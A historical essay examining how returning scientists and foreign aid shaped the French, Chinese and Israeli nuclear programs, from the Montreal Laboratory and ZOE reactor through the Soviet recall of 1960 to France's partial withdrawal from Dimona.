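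Groves worried about visits to Paris, which the Allies freed that August. Guéron's and Goldschmidt's contracts allowed them to go. When Guéron went in October, Groves had an agent follow him. Guéron met Joliot but said that neither of them mentioned uranium. Groves also delayed Joliot's travel papers to make him miss a lecture tour in the United States.

Halban then insisted on seeing Joliot, partly to settle the patents. Lord Cherwell wanted to stop him, but Anderson feared that a refusal would offend the French and damage the Canadian project. Anderson and Wallace Akers, who had directed the British program, listed what Halban could tell Joliot, including that chain reactions worked with heavy water and with graphite, and that reactors produced a new fissile element that chemists could separate. Halban was to say nothing about Los Alamos.

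Anderson needed American agreement. His message to John Winant, the American ambassador to Britain, reached Washington after Winant had left. Winant later saw the text but did not pass it to Groves. After three days without an answer from Washington, and with Halban growing impatient, Anderson telephoned Winant, who consented although he had no authority to.

Halban saw Joliot almost every day between 25 November and 4 December. He later admitted that he had gone beyond the list on four practical matters, including corrosion and reactor shielding. When he returned to New York, American agents recorded his conversations.

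Groves was furious. In a memorandum to the Secretary of War, he accused Anderson of having deliberately hidden the 1942 contracts, broken the Quebec Agreement and allowed "an uncontrolled flow of information to the French." He doubted that the four men would keep their secrecy undertakings if he let them go home with only a reminder. He expected three of them, as loyal public servants, to follow their government's orders if these conflicted with the undertakings, and Halban to follow his own interests.

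He recommended asking Joliot to postpone all French claims until after the war. If Joliot refused, he wanted all four "placed in confinement in Canada" with no contact with anyone.

The Combined Policy Committee discussed this on 22 January 1945. Chadwick and Ronald Campbell, a British member of the committee, asked what legal basis such measures had, and Chadwick warned against antagonising France. The Americans also knew that dismissing the men would hurt the Canadian reactors and might push France toward the Soviet Union. Their own analysts conceded that the Frenchmen probably already knew more than the governments would publish after the war. Groves might have accepted these consequences, since he doubted that the Canadian project would ever be vital. But the condition he had set for confinement never arose. Anderson met Joliot in London in February, found that he was demanding nothing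 for the moment, and did not mention the committee's offer.

In March the committee decided to remove only Halban. He left the laboratory on 1 April 1945 and agreed to stay in North America until at least the start of 1946. He and Kowarski also deposited with the British High Commissioner the papers they had brought from France. The other three kept their jobs until the end of the year, when Groves, alarmed by the Soviet spy case involving Alan Nunn May, hastened their departure.

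Goldschmidt's account was quite different from Groves's. He pointed out that Halban had asked to see Joliot and Anderson had kept up the contact, while neither Joliot nor the French government had approached the British. He thought Anderson had imagined an imminent French demand and so turned Groves's hostility into near-hysteria.

Both men were partly right. Akers had claimed that the Americans knew the terms of the 1942 contracts. Delime finds this untrue, so Groves had good reason to feel deceived. But Groves was guarding against the wrong visit, because de Gaulle had learned the most important political fact, that the bomb would work and was nearly ready, four months before Halban reached Paris. Joliot could wait for the technical knowledge, since several well-trained colleagues would soon return to France.

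Halban, who knew the most, was the only one who did not return then. In April 1945 Goldschmidt told Joliot, on behalf of the other Frenchmen in Montreal and of Perrin, that they did not want to work with Halban. Halban moved to Oxford after the war and returned to France only in 1955. His colleagues' dislike of him probably did as much as American pressure to keep his knowledge out of the early French program.

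### The first French reactor

De Gaulle's government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, in October 1945 and put Joliot in charge of its science. Auger became one of its commissioners, and Kowarski, Goldschmidt and Guéron joined its staff.

In March 1946 Joliot set the goal of building a heavy-water reactor similar to Zinn's, with uranium metal fuel and a modest power output. The metal was slow to make. In the summer of 1947 Goldschmidt proposed using uranium oxide, which was easier to obtain, and giving up on useful power, so that France would build something like ZEEP. Kowarski took charge. *Lew Kowarski* (Weiner, 1970) contains his account of what followed.

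The reactor, called ZOE, started on 15 December 1948, fifteen and a half months after the decision. People thought it miraculous in a country still short of food and electricity, but Kowarski said that such a reactor was quite easy to build. With heavy water, being a tenth off the best proportions of fuel and water hardly matters, and a reactor that produces almost no power needs no cooling system. He thought the difficulty was novelty, because people without first-hand experience would not have known where to begin. He could give his group rough estimates within minutes, while another member presented exact calculations without having the data for them. Kowarski had also given that colleague some of his Canadian notes on reactor calculations.

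Part of ZOE's heavy water came from the stock that Halban and Kowarski had taken out of France in 1940. It had gone to Cambridge and then to Canada, and it returned to France in 1946.

The fuel, the engineers and the suppliers were all French. Kowarski's group knew of no reliable way to make the oxide dense enough, and an idea to mix the powder with an organic glue failed. Jacques Stohr, a metallurgist with few formal qualifications, devised a method of sintering the oxide, which means heating the powder until it fuses into a solid. Kowarski had no experience from Canada that could help him. Stohr designed and built the furnaces himself and produced the several tonnes required. Roland Echard, one of Joliot's contacts, got parts from reluctant factories by threatening their managers and hinting at his connections.

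Kowarski therefore contributed the type of reactor, the judgment about which details mattered and the confidence that it would work, while the CEA's own staff solved the fuel problem and built the reactor. His estimate of his own importance comes from an interview more than twenty years later, and he tended to contrast his good sense with other people's pretensions. But he also played down the achievement by calling the reactor easy, which makes his account more believable. Delime objects to the CEA website's description of ZOE as improvised tinkering and stresses the continuity with the work in Paris, Cambridge and Canada. Judging by Kowarski's account, both descriptions fit.

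### Plutonium and Marcoule

In November 1949, at Le Bouchet, a former gunpowder works south of Paris, Goldschmidt's chemists separated France's first plutonium from ZOE's fuel. His wartime training helped most directly here, since he had already separated plutonium twice on a similarly tiny scale. The sample weighed a few milligrams at most, whereas a bomb requires kilograms. ZOE could never have made that much, and neither Goldschmidt nor anyone else at Montreal had run a plant that could.

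Those who had brought the knowledge home were also losing influence. The government dismissed Joliot in April 1950 for his Communist political activity. Kowarski told Weiner that he was losing ground from about the same time and formally began to lose his responsibilities in 1952, as the CEA pushed out people who had not attended the École Polytechnique, which trains much of France's technical elite. Goldschmidt lasted longer, running the CEA's chemistry until the end of the 1950s. He also took charge of its international relations, a role in which he took part in French help to Israel, and represented France at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

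In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan by the minister Félix Gaillard to produce plutonium on an industrial scale. The CEA chose Marcoule, on the Rhône in southern France, for the site. The first reactor there began operating in January 1956. It used graphite as its moderator, so the new plant did not build directly on Kowarski's heavy-water work. By then France had found its own uranium and had an engineering industry capable of the project, and British and American success with graphite was public knowledge.

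The chemical plant that separated Marcoule's plutonium began operating in 1958. Goldschmidt's influence is easier to trace in this plant because it extracted plutonium with a solvent, the approach he had pursued in Montreal, though it used the PUREX solvent instead of the one he had chosen there. The Montreal experience gave France chemists who knew what to look for, but French industry still had to learn how to run the plant, and the chemical company Saint-Gobain had to turn laboratory methods into a factory that workers could operate behind thick shielding.

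### The decision to build a bomb

France was not trying to build a bomb for most of the time it was acquiring these skills. Joliot opposed military work, and the governments of the Fourth Republic, which often lasted only months, avoided the question. When parliament debated the 1952 plan, a majority rejected a Communist proposal to rule out military use, which left the option open.

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held a meeting about nuclear weapons on 26 December 1954. Historians disagree about whether he approved a bomb there, and he later denied it. Within months, the CEA had a small secret office for weapon studies, led by the army officer Albert Buchalet, and money from the defence ministry. The next government continued the preparations while publicly denying that France was making a bomb. Support for a bomb grew after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain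 and France to abandon their attack on Egypt. In April 1958 Gaillard, now prime minister, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle, who returned to power that June, confirmed the plan.

On 13 February 1960 France exploded a plutonium bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, and became the fourth nuclear power. The plutonium came from Marcoule.

The Montreal work contributed little to the weapon itself. The men who returned from Canada had no equivalent of Britain's Los Alamos manual, and the weapon designers were mostly a new group of French physicists, engineers and explosives specialists. The designers did know from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that a bomb would work.

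### How much the returning scientists mattered

A few returning scientists can fairly be credited with founding the French reactor program, but much less so with founding the French bomb. Fourteen years passed between their return and the test, and politics accounted for much of that time. Britain took a little under six years from decision to test. France took just over five, if Mendès France's meeting counts as the decision. This comparison overstates France's speed, because the first Marcoule reactor was already under construction in 1954, while Britain started with no plants. Counting from the 1952 plan gives about seven and a half years, a better measure of how long the industrial work took.

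It is harder to estimate how France would have fared without the returning scientists. It would surely have built a reactor in the end, but probably later than 1948 and with more mistakes. Joliot still had his pre-war knowledge and had already decided to use heavy water by the autumn of 1944. Henry Smyth's official American account of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945, also described the main routes to a bomb in general terms. Joliot told Halban in 1944 that France would need about five years to catch up with Britain if the two countries worked under the existing arrangement.

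Saving a year or two on ZOE did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by the same amount, because the program then had to wait for parliament to fund Marcoule. It is reasonable to argue, though, that the time saved brought the bomb forward indirectly. A working reactor and a sample of plutonium gave the CEA results to show ministers in 1952, and chemists who could plan a separation plant. If ZOE had still been unfinished, Gaillard would have found it harder to ask for money to build larger reactors.

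## China after the Soviet recall of 1959 and 1960

China had far more foreign help with its plants than Britain or France did. Soviet engineers designed much of China's nuclear industry and equipped part of it. When the last Soviet specialists left in August 1960, China had made no more than laboratory quantities of fissile material. It exploded its first bomb four years later, and historians still disagree about how much credit the Soviet Union deserves.

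### What Moscow agreed to give, and why

When Mao Zedong visited Moscow in early 1950, Joseph Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet atomic test. Stalin was willing to protect China with Soviet weapons but not to help it build its own, and Shen and Xia think the visit made Mao more determined to have nuclear weapons. In October 1954 Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev for help. Khrushchev, who had not expected the request, advised Mao to spend the money on China's economy, since Soviet weapons already protected the country, but he offered a small reactor for research and training.

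On 15 January 1955 Mao and other party leaders approved a nuclear weapons program. Two days later the Soviet government publicly offered China and several East European states help with peaceful atomic energy. The two governments signed agreements on uranium prospecting and nuclear physics that year, and in 1956 they signed one on building a nuclear industry. Chinese physicists went to work at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of the institute's costs. Soviet help was officially for peaceful purposes, but Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that the Chinese had repeatedly said their main aim was to learn how to make the material for a bomb, and that Moscow had not responded.

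In 1957 Khrushchev agreed to help China with the bomb itself. Under an agreement of 15 October, the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas needed to start up an enrichment plant. It also promised missiles and help in designing a test site. A Soviet minister told the Chinese delegation that Moscow had never offered anyone such an agreement. A supplement signed in September 1958 scheduled the projects to be finished in 1959 or 1960.

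Viktor Gobarev, a historian writing in 1999, attributed this generosity to Khrushchev's romantic view of world revolution and his belief that China was his most important ally. Shen and Xia, who had newer Chinese and Russian documents, think he was repaying Mao for political support. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and on 5 July he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's view. Mao backed him. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's advanced weapons programs, had asked Arkhipov in June for help with bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov had replied that he must wait for instructions. On 22 July Arkhipov told Nie that Moscow was willing.

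The same thing had happened on a smaller scale that spring. After China helped Moscow through the crises in Poland and Hungary, the Soviets agreed to a modest missile training program they had put off for months.

The dates fit Shen and Xia's explanation well. They "strongly believe" that Khrushchev made the decision personally, to repay Mao, but they cite no document in which he gives this reason. The political scientist Roderick MacFarquhar reached the same view in the early 1980s, before the archives opened. Alliance loyalty probably counted too, since Khrushchev would hardly have rewarded Mao with bomb technology if he already saw China as an enemy. But the alliance dated from 1950, and Soviet offers improved when Khrushchev needed something from Mao, so loyalty alone is a poor explanation.

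### What arrived before the break

Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of the head of the Soviet bomb project, came to the Institute of Physics in Beijing in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists. In September 1958 the Soviets handed over the research reactor and a cyclotron at Tuoli, outside Beijing. Vorobyev's team wrote courses, supervised experiments on the reactor and helped the Chinese obtain a small amount of plutonium. According to Shen and Xia, the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The second figure probably includes technicians and other staff, but the growth was clearly enormous.

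The plants mattered more for the bomb. China planned to make both fissile materials, enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion at Lanzhou, in the north-west, and producing plutonium in a reactor and a reprocessing plant near Jiuquan, in the Gobi desert. Planners had first intended the Lanzhou site for an aircraft factory, according to NSI (2021), an American research firm. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, dates the start of construction at Lanzhou to 1958, with Soviet experts assisting. That year Moscow sent 111 people from its nuclear administration and 43 geologists to look for uranium.

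Soviet weapon scientists also came to lecture. Before they left for China in 1958, a senior official told them that the Chinese wanted to make a bomb and that they should explain how, but their orders allowed each of them to discuss only the part he had been responsible for in the Soviet design of 1951. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The lecturers covered the general physics, the explosive charge and the casing with its automatic mechanisms. They later said the Chinese had got everything they wanted within the limits set by Moscow and by the lecturers' own knowledge.

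Other Soviet advisers were less forthcoming. A 1957 report to the Soviet party leadership described advisers who had not been told what was secret. Fearing punishment, they said little or repeated what had already appeared in newspapers. Vorobyev wanted to answer his colleagues' questions but had to protect the secrets of the Soviet nuclear submarine program. The Soviet army had already retired the type of missile China received, though Soviet instructors used those missiles to train a Chinese missile force of more than 1,300 soldiers. Nie concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind.

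China did not always want to learn to build everything itself. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* describes talks between Chinese and Soviet defence officials in the autumn of 1957 about poor Soviet blueprints, training and money. A Chinese staff officer said the "best alternative" would be for the Soviets simply to provide a missile able to carry an atomic bomb. China was in a hurry, so finished weapons were worth more to it than training, but a supplier can withhold a weapon until it is delivered.

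### The refusal of June 1959

Khrushchev began to regret the agreement within a year. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, attributes the change to alarm at Mao's attitude to nuclear war. At a conference in Moscow in November 1957, Mao had said that if half of mankind died in such a war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Shen and Xia agree that the remark shocked Khrushchev, but note that aid continued smoothly afterwards. They date the damage to the summer of 1958, when China, without telling Moscow, shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan's Nationalists. Khrushchev then had to threaten nuclear retaliation on China's behalf. The two explanations are compatible, because Mao's talk about surviving a nuclear war must have seemed much more dangerous once he had started a crisis.

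A quarrel over an American missile worsened relations. During the fighting, a Sidewinder air-to-air missile fired by a Taiwanese aircraft landed in China without exploding, and the Soviets asked to examine it. The Chinese first ignored the request, then said they were still studying the missile. They handed it over only months later, without the sensor that guided it. Khrushchev retaliated by withdrawing an offer of materials on a new Soviet missile. He also began to reconsider the model bomb.

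Soviet officials stalled for months. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, then complained that it was not secure enough, and approved it only after the Chinese had tightened security. In October 1958 they again promised to deliver the model. According to a Russian account from 1996, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send them. Eventually a deputy minister telephoned the party leadership to ask what to do, and Khrushchev decided not to send the model.

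The Soviet leaders approved a letter to the Chinese party on 20 June 1959, and a diplomat handed it to Premier Zhou Enlai six days later. They wrote that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that the talks could fail if Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon. They proposed to revisit the matter in two years. They added that waiting would do no harm, because China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the full design data until then.

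The test-ban talks were only part of the reason for the Soviet letter refusing to send China a model bomb. By then Khrushchev had decided that if relations did not improve, the later China mastered atomic technology, the better. The Soviet point about timing was sound, though. China produced its first highly enriched uranium four and a half years after the letter, so its designers had time to work without the model. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal a "blunder" because he thought it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left Moscow with no leverage.

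### The recall of the specialists

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the refusal as a warning, and Soviet help did continue. In September 1959 he approved sending six more defence specialists to China. The Soviets had also agreed to help build a large cyclotron at Lanzhou, a research project separate from the enrichment plant. All nine of their engineers on the project arrived between September 1959 and March 1960, after the refusal. Su and Tian (2021), in *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron*, used the project's archives to trace what happened to the engineers.

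Relations worsened after the two countries' leaders quarrelled in October 1959. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow was reporting that Soviet officials ignored, delayed or refused every request about nuclear weapons. In March the Soviet party leadership ordered its scientists abroad to guard secrets more strictly.

The nuclear recall began in June 1960, when Moscow called home all its experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy. On 6 July eight specialists at a nuclear design institute in Beijing received orders to leave early. Two days later the five in charge of installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left China. The Soviet embassy did not formally tell the Chinese foreign ministry until 16 July that Moscow was withdrawing all its experts and advisers. The last nuclear specialists had left by 23 August.

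It is not clear how many Soviet experts had worked on China's nuclear program. Shen and Xia give one count of 233 who helped design and build its nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959, while Russian sources give a total of 640 who assisted the program. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 in his ministry. These figures may not contradict one another, because the smallest covers one kind of work and stops before the recall, and the largest comes from memory. None of them is a count of the experts still in China in the summer of 1960.

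The departing specialists took important blueprints and materials with them. A popular account, *Factory 221* (The World of Chinese, 2015), says that all blueprints, plans and data were destroyed, but it also dates the experts' withdrawal to June 1959, more than a year too early. Some specialists left important documents with their Chinese colleagues, according to the memoirs of Song Renqiong, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry.

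The Lanzhou cyclotron is the best-documented example. In early August the Soviet embassy telephoned Valentin Suslov, who led the nine engineers, and told him to withdraw his team with all the technical data by about 14 August. The Chinese managers had their technicians learn what skills they could from the engineers and study the Soviet drawings before the team took them away.

Su and Tian found the forms on which the Chinese staff recorded how each of the nine Soviet engineers reacted to the recall. At least four worked harder after the announcement than before, and only one, Alexey Zotov, became less conscientious. Vitaly Borisov left his documents behind. Georgy Isakov, who had 25 years' experience, said at his farewell dinner that it was his duty to teach young Chinese specialists everything he knew, whatever the two governments did. Suslov stopped his colleagues from handing over precision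 instruments and refused to be photographed with his hosts. But in the car to the railway station, he warned the Chinese not to use some scrap parts in the construction because they would cause losses.

Chinese officials wrote the forms, and they may have liked to record goodwill among individual Soviets. The advice's practical effects are easier to check. In 1963 the Chinese team set the cyclotron's voltage and magnet stability according to figures from two of the engineers. Moscow could order its staff to leave, but it had no practical way to check what they explained to their colleagues in the last two weeks.

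Moscow had much better control over undelivered equipment. When the engineers left, the buildings were basically complete, and workers had installed nearly 60 percent of the equipment and made about 20 percent of the adjustments to individual parts. More than 300 items never came, including some that Chinese industry could not yet make. The project office had only about twenty university graduates. The nuclear ministry sent in more scientists, several of them with experience abroad, and they finished the machine in 1963.

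### Finishing the plants and the bomb

Chinese leaders started planning to continue without Soviet help a year before the recall. In July 1959 Zhou told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would start "from the very beginning" and expected to need eight years. The program was later code-named 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959.

By then China was in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, which led to a famine that killed at least 30 million people. Zhao writes that many officials opposed spending so much on the bomb during the famine, but the leaders kept the program going. The program had already lost some people to Mao's campaigns. After a purge in 1957, the authorities labelled 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates "rightists" and sent them to the countryside.

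China's program already had some completed projects to build on. The Soviets had promised to help with 30 industrial projects, and nine were complete by September 1960. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The unfinished projects were often hard to rescue because Chinese engineers who had not mastered the technology frequently had to start over.

The Lanzhou enrichment plant was among the projects furthest along. China's official history of its nuclear industry, which the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated as *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), describes the plant as basically complete, with most of its equipment, when the Soviets stopped. NSI gives much the same description. Because the official history generally celebrates self-reliance, its account is good evidence that the Soviets left a nearly finished plant. For plutonium production,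 workers had only dug the reactor's foundations and poured its concrete base, and nobody had settled how the reprocessing plant would work.

The ministry therefore put uranium first and suspended construction of the plutonium plants, although Britain and France had both used plutonium for their first bombs. The official history attributes this decision to the Soviet withdrawal, but *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay on the program's management, dates it to April 1960. If the essay is right, China decided after the refusal but before the recall, which would fit a government that already expected to lose its partner. Either way, the choice depended on which plant the Soviets had nearly finished.

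The plant was nearly finished but still far from producing anything, and its builders had never run one. They had to prepare several thousand pieces of main equipment and kilometres of pipe for uranium hexafluoride, a radioactive gas that corrodes them. The plant also needed an uninterrupted supply of electricity, water and steam. Staff wrote their own operating procedures and practised responding to accidents. Trials began in December 1961.

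Moscow had also promised to supply the first uranium hexafluoride but never did. While construction of a full conversion plant continued, the ministry asked two institutes to build small, simplified workshops to make the gas and train staff. Chinese engineers called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The workshops were producing usable material by the end of 1960. On 14 January 1964 Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium of the required quality, three and a half years after the last Soviet installers left.

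The weapon designers worked at the same time, in a new institute in Beijing that drew in scientists from across the country. They had no test range, so they borrowed one in the suburbs from army engineers, and they used the Institute of Atomic Energy's instruments for neutron experiments. The theorists repeated their calculations for more than a year before they were satisfied that they understood the bomb's basic behaviour. By the end of 1962 the designers had a fairly systematic understanding of a uranium weapon, more than a year before China had the uranium to build one. They had started from lectures on a single old design, whereas the British had their Los Alamos manual.

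On 16 October 1964 China exploded a uranium bomb at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang. The plutonium plants, which had been little more than foundations when the Soviets left, began producing in 1966.

### The dispute over credit

The usual Chinese account is a story of betrayal followed by triumph. In *Factory 221*, for example, a few scientists with mechanical calculators and abacuses take over after the Soviets have left them nothing. Zhao observes that the Chinese memory of the Soviet reversal as an unprovoked humiliation omits what provoked it, especially Mao's views on nuclear war. The code name 596 has helped to preserve this version because it commemorates the Soviet refusal, not the earlier agreements.

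Khrushchev had the opposite interest. On 3 October 1964, shortly before the test, he told visiting Japanese politicians that China could explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had supplied the equipment and taught the Chinese how, and that it had kept no secrets from them. The restrictions on the lecturers show that the last claim was untrue. Soviet officials and scientists have also said that their help saved China at least 15 years. That is hard to believe, because China had already found uranium and had physicists with foreign doctorates.

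*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* makes the longest case against Chinese dependence on Soviet help. It attributes the program's efficiency to steady party support, Nie's willingness to let scientists run the science, and powerful patrons who protected the program from Mao's campaigns. The essay relies on a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of China's National University of Defense Technology, who show that Moscow often delivered less than it had promised. For instance, the Soviets supervised the building of the research reactor but never handed over its initial designs. Liu and Liu also concluded that China was still on course to test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left.

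That conclusion does not show that China could have managed without Soviet aid. China was on course partly because the Lanzhou plant was nearly complete, and Soviet engineers had much to do with that. The missing reactor designs are a weaker example than they seem, since China got a working reactor and learned to use it. Good management explains why China made the most of what it had, but it does not explain where the plants came from.

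Shen and Xia cite the same study by Liu and Liu but reach the opposite conclusion. They call the recall a serious blow that may have slowed China considerably, but argue that China could not have tested in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it had signed with Moscow. In an earlier book, Shen called the 1964 test "impossible" without the earlier help. The evidence supports this claim if it means only that China would have tested later. China had two routes to fissile material. The Soviets had nearly finished the one that produced enough uranium for the 1964 test, and had barely started the other, which produced nothing until 1966. The comparison is imperfect because China chose to stop work on the second route, though it did so because that route was so far behind.

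Some of the most important Chinese scientists had trained in the West, so credit for China's progress does not divide neatly between Soviet help and Chinese self-reliance. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile program, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. Yang Chengzhong, who directed the completion of the Lanzhou cyclotron, earned his at Liverpool. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Hui Zhang's history of the warhead program, draws on Chinese sources that researchers had not analysed before. According to Zhao's review, it pays particular attention to the strengths of the scientists who returned from the West. Moscow could not recall them, and they had brought home some of the physics that China might otherwise have had to learn from Soviet teachers.

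The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what China could do by itself. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates the first successful test to 28 December 1966, two years and two months after the atomic bomb. None of the other four early nuclear powers moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb so quickly. Soviet specialists had been gone for more than six years, and the Soviet lecturers had described only an early fission bomb. Chinese designers therefore deserve most of the credit for this weapon. However, they had Soviet-designed plants, and the cyclotron that the nine engineers had left unfinished at Lanzhou contributed to the research.

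## Israel's Dimona reactor after France cut back its aid

France withdrew from Israel's nuclear project in stages, beginning in 1960, a little over two years after construction started at Dimona. It gave up its official part in the reprocessing plant but agreed to finish the reactor, and French companies kept working for Israel. It stopped supplying uranium only around 1963. Israel keeps its records of the project closed, so historians rely on declassified American and British documents and on the memories of retired French officials.

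### The agreements of 1956 and 1957

*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the project to 1955, when David Ben-Gurion again became Israel's prime minister and defence minister. He asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build a nuclear program able to produce explosives. Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted Israel to rely on itself. Peres saw no need to repeat work others had already done, and looked for a foreign supplier that would sell as complete a package as possible. Israel approached the United States first, but dropped the idea in 1956 when the Americans insisted on strict controls.

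French and Israeli scientists already knew each other. Around 1953 Bergmann had sold the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, a method of treating low-grade uranium ore. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory, described the sale in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (Cohen, 1993). Bergmann asked for 100 million old francs and settled for about 60 million, and the next day the CEA received five or six books explaining the method. The method stayed secret only until 1955, when the Americans published it.

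In September 1956 Peres and Bergmann went to Paris to meet the heads of the CEA, Pierre Guillaumat, who ran its administration, and Francis Perrin, who ran its science. Goldschmidt, who was also there, recalled that the Israelis asked for "something like nuclear capacity". The Israelis expected that once the United States saw their country moving towards nuclear independence, it would probably give them the security guarantee it had always refused. Goldschmidt said that France could not have promised a bomb because it did not yet know how to make one.

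The two commissions first agreed on a small research reactor, with no reprocessing plant. French ministers approved the sale in October 1956 at Sèvres, near Paris, where France, Britain and Israel were secretly planning their attack on Egypt. After the attack failed, France became more willing to help Israel get a bomb, and Peres could say openly what he wanted. In October 1957 he signed a much larger deal for technical help and a reactor designed to produce plutonium. Cohen and Burr date the signing to 3 October in one place and to 30 October in another.

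The French prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, was losing office at the time. In his notes on the interview, published by the Wilson Center as *Bertrand Goldschmidt*, Cohen writes that Goldschmidt confirmed a story that officials had backdated the agreement by a day because the government had already fallen. In the published transcript, which has gaps, Goldschmidt says only that he was not involved at that level, so the story seems to come mainly from Peres.

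Israel bought the reactor under an agreement with the French government, and the reprocessing plant under a separate contract with Saint-Gobain, which had built the one at Marcoule. The engineering company SACM, which had helped build Marcoule, led construction of the reactor. It feared that Arab countries would blacklist it, so it worked under another company's name, with a false address. The CEA took a large cash payment for its know-how and gave the companies permission to build, and after that, Goldschmidt said, "it wasn't our problem".

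Israel arranged to get heavy water, an essential material for the reactor, without French help. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell it 20 tons from surplus British stocks. Britain shipped the heavy water directly to Israel, which promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

### French supporters and opponents

Perrin was happy to help Israel with a reactor but hesitated for days or weeks over the reprocessing plant. He and Guillaumat each had the power to represent the CEA abroad, and they had agreed to approve each other's letters. Goldschmidt carried the papers up and down two floors between them until Guillaumat, fed up, told him he wanted a yes or a no. Goldschmidt caught Perrin getting into his car and got the signature. Perrin always claimed afterwards that Goldschmidt had extorted it.

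Goldschmidt contributed more as a go-between than as a chemist, despite his wartime training in separating plutonium. He soon handed the project to his deputy because he was Jewish and did not want anyone to accuse him of favouring Israel. When Goldschmidt first saw Dimona in 1963, his hosts did not show him the underground plant. Jules Horowitz, who headed the CEA's reactor division, contributed more to the technical work, and Manes Pratt, an Israeli army engineer, ran the construction.

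The supporters had mixed motives. Guy Mollet, prime minister during the Suez crisis, reportedly felt that France owed Israel something after Israel had to withdraw from Egyptian territory. But André Finkelstein, who worked under Goldschmidt on the CEA's foreign relations, said Mollet also wanted to charge a very high price. Finkelstein told Cohen (1993), in *Interview with André Finkelstein*, that the contract even made Israel buy two dilapidated ships. The CEA also wanted the prestige of selling a reactor abroad, as Canada had done with India, though it could not announce this sale.

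François de Rose, the French foreign ministry's specialist in atomic affairs, called the Dimona project madness and asked what the Americans would say. He could do nothing because his minister, Christian Pineau, was entirely in favour. The ministry opposed the project from the start, but it needed a government that would listen.

### De Gaulle's decision in 1960

Charles de Gaulle could have stopped the project when he returned to power in June 1958. That month he ended a secret plan for France, Germany and Italy to develop arms together, including nuclear ones, but the Israeli project continued for two more years. Goldschmidt guessed that Jacques Soustelle, the pro-Israeli minister then responsible for atomic energy, had treated the Israeli project as his own business.

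In 1960 France's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, finally told de Gaulle that he must stop the plutonium plant. De Gaulle met Ben-Gurion in Paris that June. The French government ended its work on the reprocessing plant but agreed to finish the reactor.

Finkelstein attributed the cutback to the war in Algeria, where France was fighting an independence movement. He said de Gaulle acted less out of opposition to Israel than because he wanted to make peace and had to appease the Arabs. He also believed the war had earlier helped Israel by producing strong feeling against the Arab world while Mollet was in office. Goldschmidt put more weight on the foreign ministry. He said de Rose opposed any spread of nuclear weapons and probably worried about the Arabs and the Americans as well.

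Goldschmidt's account fits the decision better. The project was still secret in June 1960, so stopping part of it could not have won over Arab governments, although it might have limited the damage if the secret came out. De Gaulle stopped French help with the plant that would let Israel extract its own plutonium but allowed the reactor, which makes most sense as an attempt to keep Israel from building a bomb. But the war in Algeria may explain why he took his diplomats' advice when earlier leaders had not.

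American pressure can't explain France's decision to cut back its aid, though fear of such pressure might. The US embassy in Tel Aviv probably first heard of the reactor in late July 1960, after de Gaulle's meeting with Ben-Gurion. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, the State Department did not ask Israel for an explanation until 7 December. In November, a CEA official was still denying to an American colleague that France was helping to build a nuclear power reactor in Israel. The denial was literally true because Dimona was not a power reactor.

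Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if the Americans had discovered it a year or two earlier and pressured France and Norway. By the time the French government cut back its aid, Israel had a building site, a supplier of heavy water and contractors who knew what to build.

### The compromise and the contractors

The two governments then seem to have reached a compromise. Cohen, drawing on Peres's biography, told Goldschmidt that French government assistance was to stop, but Saint-Gobain could continue because it had contracts and money was at stake. Goldschmidt half agreed, but he had always thought that equipment deliveries stopped before the plant was finished, and he did not know how the Israelis had continued. When Cohen told Finkelstein that Couve de Murville had agreed to this compromise with Peres, Finkelstein answered only "probably".

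The compromise is plausible, since the US government later had good reason to believe that Israel had a working plant. But neither Frenchman took part in the talks, and the only account from a participant is that of Peres, who had reason to present the outcome as his own success. Goldschmidt's doubt about equipment is also worth taking seriously, though he admitted that the CEA no longer followed the companies' work. If he was right, Saint-Gobain could still have supplied engineers and drawings, but Israel would have had to get the missing equipment some other way.

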